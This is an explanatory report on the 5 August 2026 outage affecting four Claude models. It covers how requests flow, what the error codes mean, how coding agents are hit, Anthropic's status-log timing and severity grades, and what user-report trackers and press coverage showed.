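# The Claude service outage of 5 August 2026

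## What happened, and how a request reaches Claude

On Wednesday 5 August 2026, requests to four of Anthropic's AI models, Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, failed more often than normal for about seven hours. The trouble began shortly after 07:00 UTC (3 a.m. in New York). *Is Claude down for you?* (McNeal, 2026), an Android Authority article, called the event an outage and reported that all four models were back by 12:07 p.m. in New York. Anthropic's status page used the milder term "degraded performance". A copy of that entry by the monitoring company Pulsetic, *Degraded performance of multiple models* (2026), lists its severity as "Minor".

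The two descriptions are easier to reconcile than they seem. Anthropic reported "elevated errors", meaning that a larger share of requests than normal was failing, but gave no number. It would use the same phrase whether one request in fifty failed or half of them did. How severe the outage seemed to a user also depended on which product they were using and where along its path a request failed.

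### The models and the products

Anthropic's *Models overview* defines Claude as a family of large language models. These programs learn patterns from very large amounts of text and then write text of their own, one short piece (a token) at a time. The most capable Claude models in August 2026 were Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic's *Claude models explained*, as it appeared online on the day of the outage, describes them as two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 includes safety classifiers, which are filters that can decline a request. Anthropic offered Mythos 5, which lacks these filters, only by invitation through a cybersecurity programme called Project Glasswing. The prices and speeds below come from Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5*, as it stood later that month.

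| Model | Open to | Price per million tokens, input / output | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Invited organisations | $10 / $50 | Slower |
| Fable 5 | Anyone | $10 / $50 | Slower |
| Opus 5 | Anyone | $5 / $25 | Moderate |
| Sonnet 5 | Anyone | $2 / $10 | Fast |

A smaller and cheaper model, Haiku 4.5, was also on sale. It does not appear in the log entry for 5 August.

Most of this line-up was new. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were released on 9 June, suspended on 12 June to comply with US export controls, and restored on 1 July, according to a notice reproduced by Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models. Opus 5 came out on 24 July, twelve days before the outage, going by the date of Forlini's (2026) article *Anthropic debuts Claude Opus 5*. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* made it the default model on Max, a higher-priced subscription, and the strongest model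 on the Pro plan. Max subscribers who had never changed their model were therefore using one of the four failing models.

People reach these models in several ways. Claude.ai is the chat service, open to anyone with an account. Claude Code, a coding agent used mostly by programmers, lets the model read files, run commands and edit software over many steps. Claude Cowork applies the same idea to office work, inside Anthropic's desktop app. The API lets other companies' software send requests to Claude. The customers quoted in the Opus 5 announcement include makers of coding tools, a file-storage company and Lovable, an app-building service that says it has millions of users. When the API fails, Lovable's users see a fault in Lovable and may not know that Claude is involved.

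Some customers buy Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Their requests go to that provider's servers, and their error messages direct them to the provider's status page. Anthropic's status page entry for 5 August therefore gives little information about how well Claude worked for them.

### The path of one request

Suppose someone types a question for Opus 5 into claude.ai, while a company's program sends the same question to the API.

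The service has to identify who is asking, so the chat user logs in to an account and the program sends a secret string called an API key. If the login fails, the chat user sees a message such as "There was an error logging you in". Anthropic's *Troubleshoot Claude error messages* suggests turning off VPNs and browser extensions before checking the status page, so the cause is presumably often at the user's end. If the program's key is rejected, it gets the code 401. Web servers report the result of every request with a three-digit code: 200 for success, the 400s for a problem with the request or the account, and the 500s for a failure on the server's side.

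The request next reaches the front end, the machines that accept traffic from the internet. Cloudflare, a company that relays web traffic, sits in front of the API and rejects oversized requests (the limit for an ordinary message is 128 MB) before they reach Anthropic, according to Anthropic's *Claude API errors*. A front-end failure stops requests to every model. Chat users see a page that won't load, and Claude Code users see "Unable to connect to API". That message is weak evidence of an outage because the cause is usually the user's own network, proxy or firewall, according to Anthropic's *Error reference*, the Claude Code manual as of May 2026.

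The service then checks the request against usage limits. For API customers, Anthropic's *Rate limits* lists per-minute limits on requests, input tokens and output tokens, set separately for each class of model. Under this "token bucket" method, an organisation's allowance refills continuously, each request uses some of it, and the service refuses a request when too little remains. Anthropic warns that it may enforce a limit of 60 requests a minute as one a second, so a short burst can exceed the limit even when the minute's total is below 60. Subscribers have a weekly limit and, on most plans, a five-hour one. A subscriber who reaches a limit sees a message such as "5-hour limit reached", with the time at which access returns.

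A request that passes goes to servers running the model it names. In claude.ai, Claude Code and Cowork, a request that trips Opus 5's cybersecurity classifiers goes by default to the older Opus 4.8, and Anthropic arranged for biology requests blocked on Fable 5 to go to Opus 5. A user can therefore depend on a model they didn't choose. If the chosen model lacks capacity, the chat user sees a message about "unexpected capacity constraints", and Claude Code may suggest another model. Anthropic's manual gives the example of a prompt to switch from a busy Opus to Sonnet. That was poor advice on 5 August, because Sonnet 5 was failing too.

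Inference, or running the model, happens on accelerator chips, which perform huge numbers of multiplications at once. The chips process the whole question first, then compute the answer one token at a time, with each token depending on all those before it. A large model needs more memory than one chip has, so several chips work on a request together, and a fault in one can spoil the reply. Users experience a failure at this stage as a long wait followed by an error, with code 500 if something broke or 504 if the request timed out.

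Finally, the reply streams back as the chips produce it, which is why words appear on the screen a few at a time. The server has to send its status code before the first word, so a reply that breaks off halfway has already been sent with code 200, the code for success. The chat user sees an answer that stops mid-sentence, but a measure of the outage based on error codes would miss that request.

### What 429, 500 and 529 mean

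A 429 error usually means that the customer has hit a limit. Of the codes a Claude customer is likely to see, it is the one that usually has nothing to do with an outage. But Claude Code has a separate message for a brief throttle on Anthropic's side, "Server is temporarily limiting requests (not your usage limit)", and Anthropic's *错误*, a Chinese version of the API error guide, says that a sudden jump in one organisation's traffic can also cause a 429.

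Code 500 means something unexpected went wrong inside Anthropic's systems. The customer's prompt, settings and account did not cause the error. The standard advice is to try again, waiting longer after each attempt.

Code 529 means the service is overloaded because too many requests are arriving from all users combined. The failed request doesn't count against anyone's quota. Waiting helps, and switching models may help too, because Anthropic tracks capacity separately for each model.

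Anthropic's entry does not show which of these codes people received on 5 August. Many 529s would suggest too much demand, while many 500s would suggest something was broken. "Elevated errors" can include overload. TNW's *Claude outage hits multiple models again* reported that during a similar fault on 24 August, users saw "529 Overloaded" in the Claude interface while the status page listed only elevated errors.

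Anthropic's guidance is inconsistent on whether capacity problems appear on its status page. Its help page for chat users says that capacity constraints "are not outages" and will not appear there, because the status page is for disruptions that leave Claude "unavailable or significantly degraded for all or most users". Its manual for Claude Code sends people with a 529 error to the status page to look for "capacity notices". Read literally, the help page implies that the 5 August incident was a technical fault affecting most users, because it has a status page entry. That is hard to reconcile with its "Minor" rating, so it seems unwise to treat the definition as evidence either way.

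### Why models fail alone or together

Each model has its own capacity, so one can run short or break while the others keep working. A problem with one model affects every product that offers it. This happened with Opus 5 on 26 July, two days after its launch. Anthropic's *Elevated errors for Opus 5* (2026) names only that model but lists claude.ai, the developer console, the API, Claude Code and Cowork as affected.

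But the models also share the front end, the account and limit checks, and probably much of the software and hardware behind them. A fault in a shared part takes down several models at once. Mythos and Fable share the most because they are one model, and they tend to fail and recover together. Anthropic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) describes a fault on 16 July in which most models recovered before Fable 5 and Mythos 5. On 22 September, Anthropic reported that both families were back to normal while Opus 5 was still failing.

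Even Anthropic's engineers can be unsure how far a fault extends while it is under way. On 18 August the company first listed five models "and other Claude models", then narrowed the list to Opus 5 alone within the hour.

On 5 August, four models failed both on claude.ai and through the API, according to IsDown's *Degraded performance of multiple models* (2026), another monitoring company's copy of the log. A broken front end would also have stopped Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic did not list. This suggests that the fault was deeper in the system, in something the four models shared and Haiku perhaps did not. The evidence is not conclusive, because Anthropic's lists are not always complete. For a wider fault on 24 August, Anthropic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) names three models and then adds "other Claude models". Before the main incident on 5 August closed, Anthropic opened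 another for Opus 5 alone, which lasted 44 minutes according to IsDown's *Degraded performance for Claude Opus 5* (2026).

### Why an agent suffers differently from a chat

A chat exchange is one request, so if it fails, the person loses one reply and can send the message again a minute later. A coding agent such as Claude Code turns one instruction into a long chain of requests. The model's reply contains a tool call, such as opening a file or running a test. Claude Code carries it out and sends the result back with the conversation so far. This cycle repeats until the job is done, and every request in it has to succeed.

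If each request fails independently with probability *p* and is not retried, a job that needs *n* requests finishes with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a failure rate of 5%, chosen only for illustration, a chat user gets an answer 95 times in 100, but an agent that needs 100 requests finishes fewer than 1 job in 100.

Anthropic's software development kit retries a failed request up to twice by default. If failures were independent, this would let about 99 of 100 such jobs finish at a 5% failure rate, but only 6 or 7 at a 30% rate. Claude Code retries up to ten times, which would be enough even at 30%. But failures in an outage come in bunches. When a model's servers are down for ten minutes, every attempt during that time fails.

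Repeating a request is also not always safe. If the connection breaks after the model has issued a complete tool call, sending the request again could run the same command twice. Claude Code therefore doesn't resend it, according to a later edition of Anthropic's manual. The program keeps whatever the model finished, runs the completed tool calls and continues from their results, with a warning where the response may be incomplete. Versions before 2.1.199 discarded the partial output and reported the whole turn as an error, so a programmer's experience on 5 August could depend on how recently they had updated.

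The worst case is a job that stops in the middle. *UNAVAILABLE (code 503)*, a complaint on Google's developer forum about an older Claude model that Google was serving, says a capacity error could occur at any step, leave a set of edits half done, and make the model behave oddly when prompted to continue. This is one customer's account of another company's servers, but the mechanism is the same. Agents that hand parts of a job to helper agents are also vulnerable because a helper whose requests keep failing stops early and may return only part of its work.

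An agent can stall even when its own model is working. In Claude Code's "auto mode", a separate model call checks whether each risky action is safe to run without asking the user. If the model used for that check is unavailable, the action doesn't run. According to the May 2026 edition of the manual, reading, searching and editing inside the working folder skip the check, so the agent could still do those.

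Switching to a working model also costs money. Each model has its own cache of the conversation, so the new model has to process the whole conversation again. In a chat that is a few paragraphs, but for an agent several hours into a job it can be hundreds of thousands of tokens, charged at the prices in the table above.

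## What Anthropic's status log recorded

Anthropic logs faults on its status page. Staff open an entry when they notice a problem, add short posts while they work on it, and mark each post "investigating", "identified", "monitoring" or "resolved". Each entry has its own page, but the main status page shows only about the last two weeks of entries. On 26 August it went back only to 12 August.

Monitoring companies keep copies for longer. Pulsetic and IsDown each copied the main entry for 5 August, and their versions have identical times and wording, so a copying error is unlikely. A third tracker, NoCrash's *Is Claude / Anthropic down?*, links both 5 August entries to Anthropic's official pages, but its end times are unreliable. It lists the main incident as ending at 07:08 UTC, three minutes after Anthropic's first post, and a fault on 4 August as lasting two minutes, although Anthropic kept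 that entry open for 71 minutes.

### The day in UTC

Anthropic posted six times on 5 August, across two entries.

| Time (UTC) | Entry | Stage | Content of the post |
|---|---|---|---|
| 07:05 | Four models | Identified | Anthropic has found the cause and is working on a fix |
| 09:13 | Four models | Identified | Work on the fix continues |
| 13:08 | Four models | Monitoring | A fix is in place and Anthropic is watching for recovery |
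| 13:51 | Opus 5 only | Identified | Anthropic has found the cause of errors on Opus 5 and is working on a fix |
| 14:14 | Four models | Resolved | The incident is over |
| 14:34 | Opus 5 only | Resolved | The incident is over |

The fix came 6 hours 3 minutes after the first post, and Anthropic closed the main incident after 7 hours 9 minutes. The two entries overlap by 23 minutes and together span 7 hours 29 minutes.

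Anthropic posted nothing between 09:13 and 13:08 UTC, a gap of almost four hours. The 09:13 note included no estimate of when the fix would arrive.

Anthropic probably added Sonnet 5 to the list of models in the first post after writing it. The web address of IsDown's copy still contains an older title, which names Mythos 5, Fable 5 and Opus 5 but not Sonnet 5. The post has "and" before Opus 5 and then lists Sonnet 5 after it, as if someone had added a fourth name to a finished list of three. Anthropic made no separate post about the addition, so the longer list carries the 07:05 timestamp. It is unclear when the company learned that Sonnet 5 was failing too.

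McNeal updated the Android Authority article at 12:07 p.m. in New York (16:07 UTC) to say that all the models were back. Anthropic had closed its last log entry an hour and a half earlier, so the time of the article's update shouldn't be used to measure the outage.

### Whose working day it hit

The next table converts the main times to local time and counts how much of a nine-to-five working day fell within the outage.

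| City | First post | Fix in place | Last entry closed | Working time before the fix | Working time before the last entry closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 00:05 | 06:08 | 07:34 | None | None |
| New York | 03:05 | 09:08 | 10:34 | 8 min | 1 h 34 min |
| London | 08:05 | 14:08 | 15:34 | 5 h 8 min | 6 h 34 min |
| Delhi | 12:35 | 18:38 | 20:04 | 4 h 25 min | 4 h 25 min |
| Tokyo | 16:05 | 22:08 | 23:34 | 55 min | 55 min |

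London was hit hardest, followed by Delhi. In San Francisco, where Anthropic has its headquarters, the whole outage happened between midnight and early morning. The timing may partly explain why Anthropic posted so few updates, but it posted five during the fault of 24 August, which ran from late evening into the night in California.

If the fix stopped the errors at 13:08, most users in New York lost a few minutes at the start of the day. Opus 5 users there faced further disruption, because Anthropic reported new errors on that model at 9:51 a.m. local time.

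### When the errors began and stopped

The first post went up at 07:05, but the errors probably began earlier, because Anthropic said it had already found the cause by then, and that normally takes time. On 24 August, users had been seeing errors for 16 minutes before Anthropic posted "investigating", and it took another 21 minutes to post "identified".

Some entries give the time when users were first affected, which shows how long Anthropic took to publish its first post. In twelve such entries from 2026 about Claude's main products, the delay ranged from six minutes to almost four hours, and in seven it was under 20 minutes. The shortest delay was on 16 June, in Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2026). On 3 February the delay was 54 minutes, according to the times in IsDown's *Elevated errors on Claude Opus 4.5* (2026).

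Two of the twelve entries opened at "identified", as the 5 August entry did, and both were late. Anthropic's *Service disruption on Claude services* (2026), about a fault on 18 June, was first posted 46 minutes after the errors began and one minute after they ended. The other, on 14 August, was first posted almost four hours after the stated start. That delay may be too high, because the entry began as a note about Fable 5 and later expanded to Claude services in general, so the stated start could be that of the wider fault.

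Two cases are too few to estimate a delay for 5 August, and Anthropic's staff use the stage labels loosely. The first post in Anthropic's *Degraded performance for Claude Fable 5.2* (2026), from 27 November, is labelled "identified", but Anthropic wrote in the text that it was still investigating. On 5 August the label and the text agreed, but the text was a stock sentence that Anthropic also used on 14, 19 and 24 August with different model names. Whoever posted it might have known which models were failing but not yet why. The six hours that followed make this more plausible, although some faults are hard to repair even once found.

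The logged end time is also uncertain, and is probably too late. Anthropic tends to wait before closing an entry. It waited 39 minutes after the last errors on 18 June and 54 minutes on 24 August. The entry for this outage was open for 7 hours 9 minutes, but the errors may have started before it opened and stopped before it closed. "About seven hours" is therefore a fair description of the outage's length, while including the minutes would be falsely precise.

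### The second fault, on Opus 5

Anthropic opened the Opus 5 entry 43 minutes after deploying the main fix, while it was still watching for recovery. At 14:14 it declared the four-model incident resolved. Opus 5 was one of the four models, but its own entry stayed unresolved for another 20 minutes, according to IsDown's copy. Anyone who read only the main entry would have thought Opus 5 was working again.

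The separate entry on 5 August could have recorded a relapse or a new fault. A relapse would have a precedent in the 16 June incident, when Anthropic announced a fix at 18:00 UTC but Opus 4.8 kept failing until 19:20. The company kept that whole incident in one entry and afterwards described two phases. If it normally files relapses under the original entry, the separate entry on 5 August suggests a new fault. But one earlier case doesn't establish a rule, and the person on duty may have found it clearer to open a new entry.

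The timing favours a relapse, since Opus 5 had only just recovered from the main fault. But Opus 5 had its own problems on other days, including 26 July and 18 August, so a coincidence is plausible. Anthropic gave no cause for either fault.

### The faults of 3 and 4 August

Anthropic had logged five other faults in the two days before the outage. The first began at 12:52 UTC on 3 August and affected several models on claude.ai, the API and the developer console. Anthropic had a fix in place after 38 minutes and closed the entry after 85 minutes, according to IsDown's *Error rates across multiple models* (2026).

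The next three incidents involved only Sonnet 5. The first opened at 15:13 the same afternoon, and error rates were back to normal by 15:20, according to IsDown's *Degraded performance on Claude Sonnet 5* (2026). Sonnet 5 had problems again the next morning, from 06:16 to 06:55 according to IsDown's *Elevated errors on Claude Sonnet 5* (2026), and from 11:27 to 11:52 according to another IsDown entry with the same title.

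The fifth fault, which differed in kind from the others, prevented some users from logging in to claude.ai or Claude Code through OAuth on the evening of 4 August. OAuth is a method that lets one program use an account held with another service. Some requests to models also failed. IsDown's *Elevated errors across many models* (2026) records that Anthropic opened the entry at 20:48, reported at 21:04 that success rates had recovered, and closed it at 21:59. The entry was closed nine hours before the first post of 5 August.

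These faults could be a build-up, especially as Sonnet 5 failed on all three days. NoCrash also lists no faults from 6 to 11 August, after two weeks in which the longest clear stretch was two days. This would fit a lasting repair on 5 August to a problem that had been causing trouble all week.

But faults were common at the time. NoCrash lists 16 in the twelve days before 3 August, five of them on 22 July alone, so five in two days is high but not extraordinary. Anthropic also seems to have added Sonnet 5 to the 5 August entry late, which would be odd if the trouble had spread from that model. The login fault began in a different part of the system. None of Anthropic's posts connects any of the five faults to the next day's outage, and the pattern alone is too weak to establish a link.

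### What "minor" means

The three trackers that graded the 5 August incident all put it at the bottom of their scales. Pulsetic and IsDown call it "minor", and NoCrash calls it a "smaller problem". The trackers take their data from Anthropic's feed, and Anthropic sets the level itself, so these are not independent judgments. *Claude is in a major outage* (2026), an article on the programmers' site DEV, reports that during a fault on 23 June, for example, Anthropic marked the impact as critical on the incident record.

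The grades appear to follow the labels on the status page. "Degraded performance" becomes minor, "partial outage" becomes major, and "major outage" becomes critical. The label also affects the published uptime figures, because the page's daily history marks only partial and major outages.

A grade says little about how long a fault lasted:

| Date | Fault | Time open | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 July | Many models | About 5 h | Major |
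| 4 August | Logins and some model requests | 1 h 11 min | Major |
| 5 August | Four models | 7 h 9 min | Minor |
| 16 August | Logins, then all main products | About 35 min | Critical |
| 20 August | Several models | About 28 min | Major |

The 16 August incident, recorded in Pulsetic's *Service disruption on Claude services* (2026), lasted a twelfth as long as the 5 August outage but was graded two steps higher. The 20 August fault, recorded in IsDown's *Elevated errors on requests to multiple models* (2026), was shorter still. Anthropic seems to grade by how badly a product is failing at a given moment. This is reasonable, because someone who can't log in can't use any model, while someone who gets an error from Opus 5 may succeed on the next try. But the grade doesn't account for duration, and a mild fault that lasts all day can disrupt users more than a severe one that ends within half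 an hour.

The severity label doesn't track complaints very well either. Pulsetic's *Claude Status · History · Incident #6173* (2026) shows user reports peaking at 2 an hour during the "major" login fault of 4 August and at 85 an hour during the "minor" incident the next day.

The fault on 30 July is probably the best comparison. According to IsDown's copy of that day's entry, Sonnet 5, Opus 5, Fable 5 and two older models had intermittent problems for almost five hours. Anthropic graded that fault one step more severe than the one on 5 August, which lasted longer. The "minor" grade is some evidence that a smaller share of requests failed on 5 August, but it would be much stronger evidence if Anthropic had published the error rates or the threshold at which degraded performance becomes a partial outage.

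### How far to trust the log

The log is strong evidence that a seven-hour fault occurred and that the four named models were involved, because a company has little reason to invent a fault in its own product. It is also the only public source for some of the facts, since only Anthropic can compare error rates across all its customers and knows when it deployed a fix. Staff post during the fault, so the times don't depend on anyone's memory.

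However, people posting updates during a fault know only part of what is happening, and they work for the company whose product has failed. They can make a fault look small without saying anything false, by posting late, choosing a mild label or leaving out the numbers. Haste would produce the same omissions, and readers can't tell from the log whether an omission was deliberate.

IsDown lists only claude.ai and the API as affected on 5 August. This is poor evidence that Claude Code was unaffected, because IsDown lists the same two products for the login fault of 4 August, and Anthropic's own text about that fault also names Claude Code.

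The log itself can also fail. On 14 August, some users couldn't reach the status page because its certificate, the file a browser uses to check that a site is genuine, was invalid. Anthropic's entry about the problem was open for almost three hours. A tracker that depends on the page could have missed a Claude fault during that time.

The most serious gap for 5 August is the missing detail, since the log's format allows for more. On 16 June Anthropic gave an error rate of around 10%, with start and end times for each phase. In November it blamed a fault in its Microsoft 365 connector on an incident at Microsoft. It has also reported causes within its own systems. *Incident History*, a copy of the log from March 2026, includes Anthropic's explanation that its main database slowed down after routine maintenance, causing failed requests on claude.ai and blocking new logins to Claude Code.

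The 5 August entry has no error rate, no cause and no separate times for when users were affected. Anthropic did not add these details in the week after the outage. IsDown's copies from 5 and 12 August contain the same four posts, and in the last one Anthropic says only that the incident "has been resolved".

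## What user reports and the press showed

Anthropic's log doesn't show when the errors of 5 August began or how many people they affected. User reports can sometimes help establish both. On 3 September, when ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had faults, complaints rose before the companies posted anything, according to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime*. But very few numbers are available for 5 August, and they need careful interpretation.

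### How Downdetector works

Downdetector, the best-known site for user reports, launched in 2012 and belongs to Ookla, a company that measures internet performance. It tracks over 12,000 services and has separate sites for 45 countries, according to a copy of the Wikipedia article *Downdetector*.

Someone who can't use Claude files a report on Downdetector and picks a type of problem, such as a connection failure or an app crash. The site records the person's location. It also collects complaints from X and material from forums and official status pages, according to *How DownDetector Works* (martinuke0, 2026). That source is a personal blog rather than Downdetector's documentation, so the details may be slightly off.

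Every large service always gets some complaints, so Downdetector calculates a baseline, the usual number of reports for that service at a given time of day, day of the week and place. It declares a problem when reports stay well above the baseline for long enough. The company doesn't publish the exact thresholds (martinuke0, 2025). Each country has its own baseline, so a surge in the US doesn't trigger a warning in India.

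This method detects sudden failures much better than mild ones. Thousands of people complain within minutes when nobody can log in, but when one request in fifty fails for seven hours, most people try again, succeed and never visit Downdetector. If Anthropic's "minor" grade was fair, the 5 August outage was probably closer to the mild kind.

### Why a count is not a number of affected users

Most people who see an error don't report it. Users of Lovable and other products built on Claude would probably complain about those products, if they complained at all. Failed requests from programs that run overnight don't generate user reports.

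Some reports also come from people whose service is working. On 3 September Downdetector collected around 500 reports about Google's Gemini, although Google posted no outage notice that day. Google may have had a small fault that it didn't log, but some of those users probably had a problem with their own connection, or had heard that AI services were down. A Claude subscriber who has reached a usage limit can file a report too.

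The figures also depend on who uses Downdetector. During the fault of 24 August, the site recorded more than 1,300 reports in the US and just over 180 in India, according to the Free Press Journal, an Indian newspaper. Anthropic first posted about that fault at 10:36 a.m. in India, which was 1:06 a.m. in New York. The US may well have more Claude users, but it produced about seven times as many reports even though it was night there, which suggests that Americans are also much more likely to report a fault.

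Press articles usually quote a reading from Downdetector's chart. TechRadar's *Claude was down for many* (2026) describes an outage on 23 June in which reports started to climb at 10:02 a.m. New York time, peaked at 7,119 at 10:13, and then fell back to baseline. A running total can't fall, so 7,119 must be the number of reports in some short interval. More people than that reported a problem over the whole outage, and a reporter who checked the chart an hour after the peak would have seen a much lower figure.

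This may be why accounts of the same fault differ so much. Business Today (2026) cites nearly 500 user reports for 24 August but doesn't give a country or a time. The split by product also varies. In the Free Press Journal's figures for India, 55% of reports concerned Claude Code, 21% the chat service and 14% the app. Outlook Business' *Claude users reported problems across Chat, Code, the app and API* gives 41%, 31% and 19% respectively for the same day.

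ThousandEyes, a company that detects outages with its own automated measurements, argues that crowdsourced reports reflect "user sentiment" and can be inaccurate. It has a commercial reason to think so, but the examples above support the claim. Automated measurements can also miss faults. A probe that only loaded the claude.ai home page would probably have detected nothing wrong on 5 August, because the fault seems to have been in the models and not the website.

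### The counts for 5 August

The only traceable Downdetector count for the day comes from Brazil. In *Claude caiu?*, an article on the technology site Canaltech, Fischer (2026) reported more than 127 complaints in Brazil in the early morning. Reports were also rising on Downdetector's US site, but Fischer gave no number for them. The article appeared at 12:55 UTC, 13 minutes before Anthropic announced its fix.

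The Brazilian figure is hard to interpret. Anthropic's first post went up at 4:05 a.m. Brasília time, so a count from the early morning covers hours when most Brazilians were asleep or not yet at work. The rise in US complaints is ambiguous too. The article came out at almost 9 a.m. New York time, and complaints would have risen as people started work even if the error rate had stayed the same. Comparing complaints with their usual level for that hour would separate the two effects.

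The only hourly figure is Pulsetic's peak of 85 user reports an hour, far above its peak the day before. Downdetector has recorded thousands of reports in other outages, but the two services have different audiences, so their counts are not very comparable.

No US total, hourly series or split by product appears to be available. An hourly series from Downdetector would probably be the best public evidence of when the errors began, and a split by product could show whether Claude Code users were affected.

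### A tracker with no entry for the day

Outage.Report is a smaller tracker that combines user reports with posts on X. Its Claude page, *Is Claude down?*, has no entry for 5 August. As of 24 August, the page's 90-day history listed problems on seven days: 18, 22 and 23 June, 17 and 29 July, and 16 and 18 August.

This tracker misses large faults, so the omission is weak evidence that hardly anyone noticed the outage. The tracker has no entry for 28 April, when Tom's Guide's *Claude AI was down* (2026) reported nearly 3,000 complaints on Downdetector within an hour, or for the intermittent fault of 30 July, which Anthropic graded as major. Its entry for 15 April, when Downdetector's count passed 20,000, gives a duration of 21 minutes and no report count.

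The main reason is probably a small audience. The 24 August copy of the page was made while Claude was failing, and it shows one user report in the previous 24 hours. Nearly all the other signals were posts on X.

Outage.Report has no entry for 5 August, probably because its users never complained in a tight enough cluster to stand out from the baseline. The hour of the outage doesn't explain the omission, since the site registered the fault of 18 June, which it dates to 07:00 UTC, almost the same time of day as Anthropic's first post on 5 August. It counted 48 reports of that fault in 45 minutes and listed three countries, Greece, India and the Philippines. The site also doesn't need many complaints to open an entry, since it recorded a "disruption" on 17 July after only nine reports.

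Outage.Report missed the outage, as one would expect if a modest share of requests failed over a long period. This fits the "minor" grade but is weak evidence for it, because the tracker also missed the fault of 30 July, which lasted longer and was supposedly more severe. The omission seems to show mostly that Outage.Report is poor at detecting intermittent faults.

### Other Claude outages by report count

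Among the counts of user reports below, the largest for a Claude outage in 2026 is from 15 April, when users had trouble logging in as well as getting replies. Newsweek's *Claude Down* (2026) tracked the number as it rose. OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Experiences Brief Service Outage* (2026), an AI-written summary of news coverage, gives a figure for a shorter fault in late July.

| Date | Reports on the tracking site | Country | When the count was taken (UTC) | Source |
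|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 April | Over 7,000 | Not stated | 15:02 | Newsweek |
| 15 April | Over 15,000 | Not stated | About 15:27 | Newsweek |
| 15 April | Over 20,000 | Not stated | Later, no time given | Newsweek |
| 28 April | 2,700 | Not stated | 18:05 | Tom's Guide |
| 23 June | 7,119 | US | 14:13 (peak) | TechRadar |
| About 27 July | Over 2,000 | Not stated | Not stated | OECD |
| 5 August | Over 127 | Brazil | Early morning in Brazil | Fischer |
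| 24 August | Over 1,300 | US | Not stated | Free Press Journal |
| 24 August | Over 180 | India | Not stated | Free Press Journal |
| 3 September | About 1,400 | US | Not stated (peak) | Notebookcheck |

The table has no Downdetector figure for 18 August. Outage.Report counted 61 reports over about two hours that day, but that count is not directly comparable with Downdetector's figures.

The table has no Brazilian figure from another day to compare with the Brazilian count for 5 August, so it doesn't show that 5 August ranks lowest. The closest match is India's 180 for 24 August, which was recorded in the middle of the working morning there.

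The time of day also affects the number of reports. The three biggest counts with a known time, on 15 April, 28 April and 23 June, were all recorded between 10 a.m. and early afternoon in New York. Most of the 5 August outage happened while Americans slept, so even a severe fault would probably have produced fewer US reports than a similar one at noon.

Even at night, a fault can produce many user reports. The fault on 24 August lasted from about 1 a.m. to 4:30 a.m. in New York and produced over 1,300 US reports. That was nearly as many as the peak on 3 September, when the longer of Claude's two faults ran through the New York morning. A US count for 5 August would therefore have been informative despite the hour.

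The apparent size of an outage also depends on when the count is taken. On 15 April the count more than doubled in about 25 minutes, so a reporter who filed at 15:02 would have described a much smaller outage than one who filed at 15:27.

### Ookla's study of 471 days

Ookla analyst Luke Kehoe used the company's full Downdetector data to compare AI services over a longer period. His study covers US reports from 1 January 2025 to 16 April 2026 about ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and two cloud platforms, AWS and Azure. Users filed 3.7 million reports about the six services, according to ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows*.

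Kehoe counted "high-signal disruption days", days when a service received more than ten times its median daily number of reports. The four AI apps had a combined 6 such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Of those 51, Claude had 39, Gemini 7, Copilot 3 and ChatGPT 2.

Users filed almost no reports about Claude in early 2025. Reports began to arrive steadily in mid-July, and users filed 314,996 in the first quarter of 2026, with nearly three times as many in March as in February. The total came from more than one outage. Ookla found that the disruption clustered around surges in demand, new model releases and periods of instability, as use of Claude Code and Cowork grew quickly.

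ChatGPT had larger spikes, including about 68,000 reports on 2 December 2025, but its median daily count fell from 2,157 in April 2025 to 1,166 in April 2026, while OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly users. Copilot drew far fewer reports at weekends, presumably because people use it mostly for work.

A fault at AWS on 20 October 2025 led to 315,342 US user reports, according to nocode.tech, a site for people who build software without writing code. That was slightly more than the number of reports about Claude in the first quarter of 2026.

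None of these figures can show where a fault occurred, and even a complete set of reports for 5 August would not establish the cause. Kehoe's study divides an AI service into layers, from the app people see, through login and capacity allocation, down to the cloud provider and the network. IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla*, an article from an association of communications engineers, stresses that a fault in any of them can make a prompt fail.

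### Whether growth explains Claude's disruption days

Comparing each service with its own median should account for any growth in Claude's users. More users file more complaints, which would mean more days with many reports even if the service were just as reliable as before. But if users and complaints both double, the median doubles too, and an ordinary day is no closer to the threshold.

But this works only if the median keeps up with the growth, and judging by the published figures, it apparently didn't for Claude. If all 314,996 reports in the quarter had fallen on the 39 disruption days, those days would have averaged 8,077 reports each. All 39 days exceeded the threshold, so the threshold must have been lower than that average. Since the threshold is ten times the median, the median must have been below 808.

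IEEE ComSoc gives an average of 2,830 reports a day for March 2026, which must be at least three and a half times the median Ookla used. (The 2,830 is probably a median too, because if it were a mean, January would have had about 200,000 reports, more than twice as many as March.) So a day in March needed less than three times that month's usual number of reports, and possibly much less, to count as a tenfold disruption.

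Ookla probably calculated one median for all 471 days. Claude had almost no reports for the first 195 or so, which would pull its median down to the level of a quiet day in the second half of 2025. ChatGPT had plenty of reports throughout, so its threshold stayed high. If Ookla did use a single median, comparing Claude's 39 days with ChatGPT's two is unfair to Claude, and some of the 39 may have been fairly ordinary days for a service that had become popular.

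Growth in users is still unlikely to explain all of the complaints. ChatGPT's median fell while its audience grew, so more users don't necessarily mean more complaints. Complaints also clustered around model releases and demand surges, which suggests real failures, although releases attract new users too. Faults were still frequent in Anthropic's own log in the summer of 2026.

Growth can also cause real failures when demand rises faster than a company can add servers. Ookla calls this "scale-up volatility" and names Claude as the clearest example. Claude probably did become less dependable in early 2026, though the figure of 39 days probably overstates the decline.

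The study ended almost four months before the August outage. It is unknown whether 5 August would qualify as a disruption day, since determining that would require a US total for the whole day.

### What the press added

Four articles from the day carry publication times between 12:55 and 15:31 UTC, so the earliest came out almost six hours after Anthropic's first post. Only Fischer's appeared between Anthropic's updates of 09:13 and 13:08. It relied on the notice from 07:05, so it had no information on how the repair was going.

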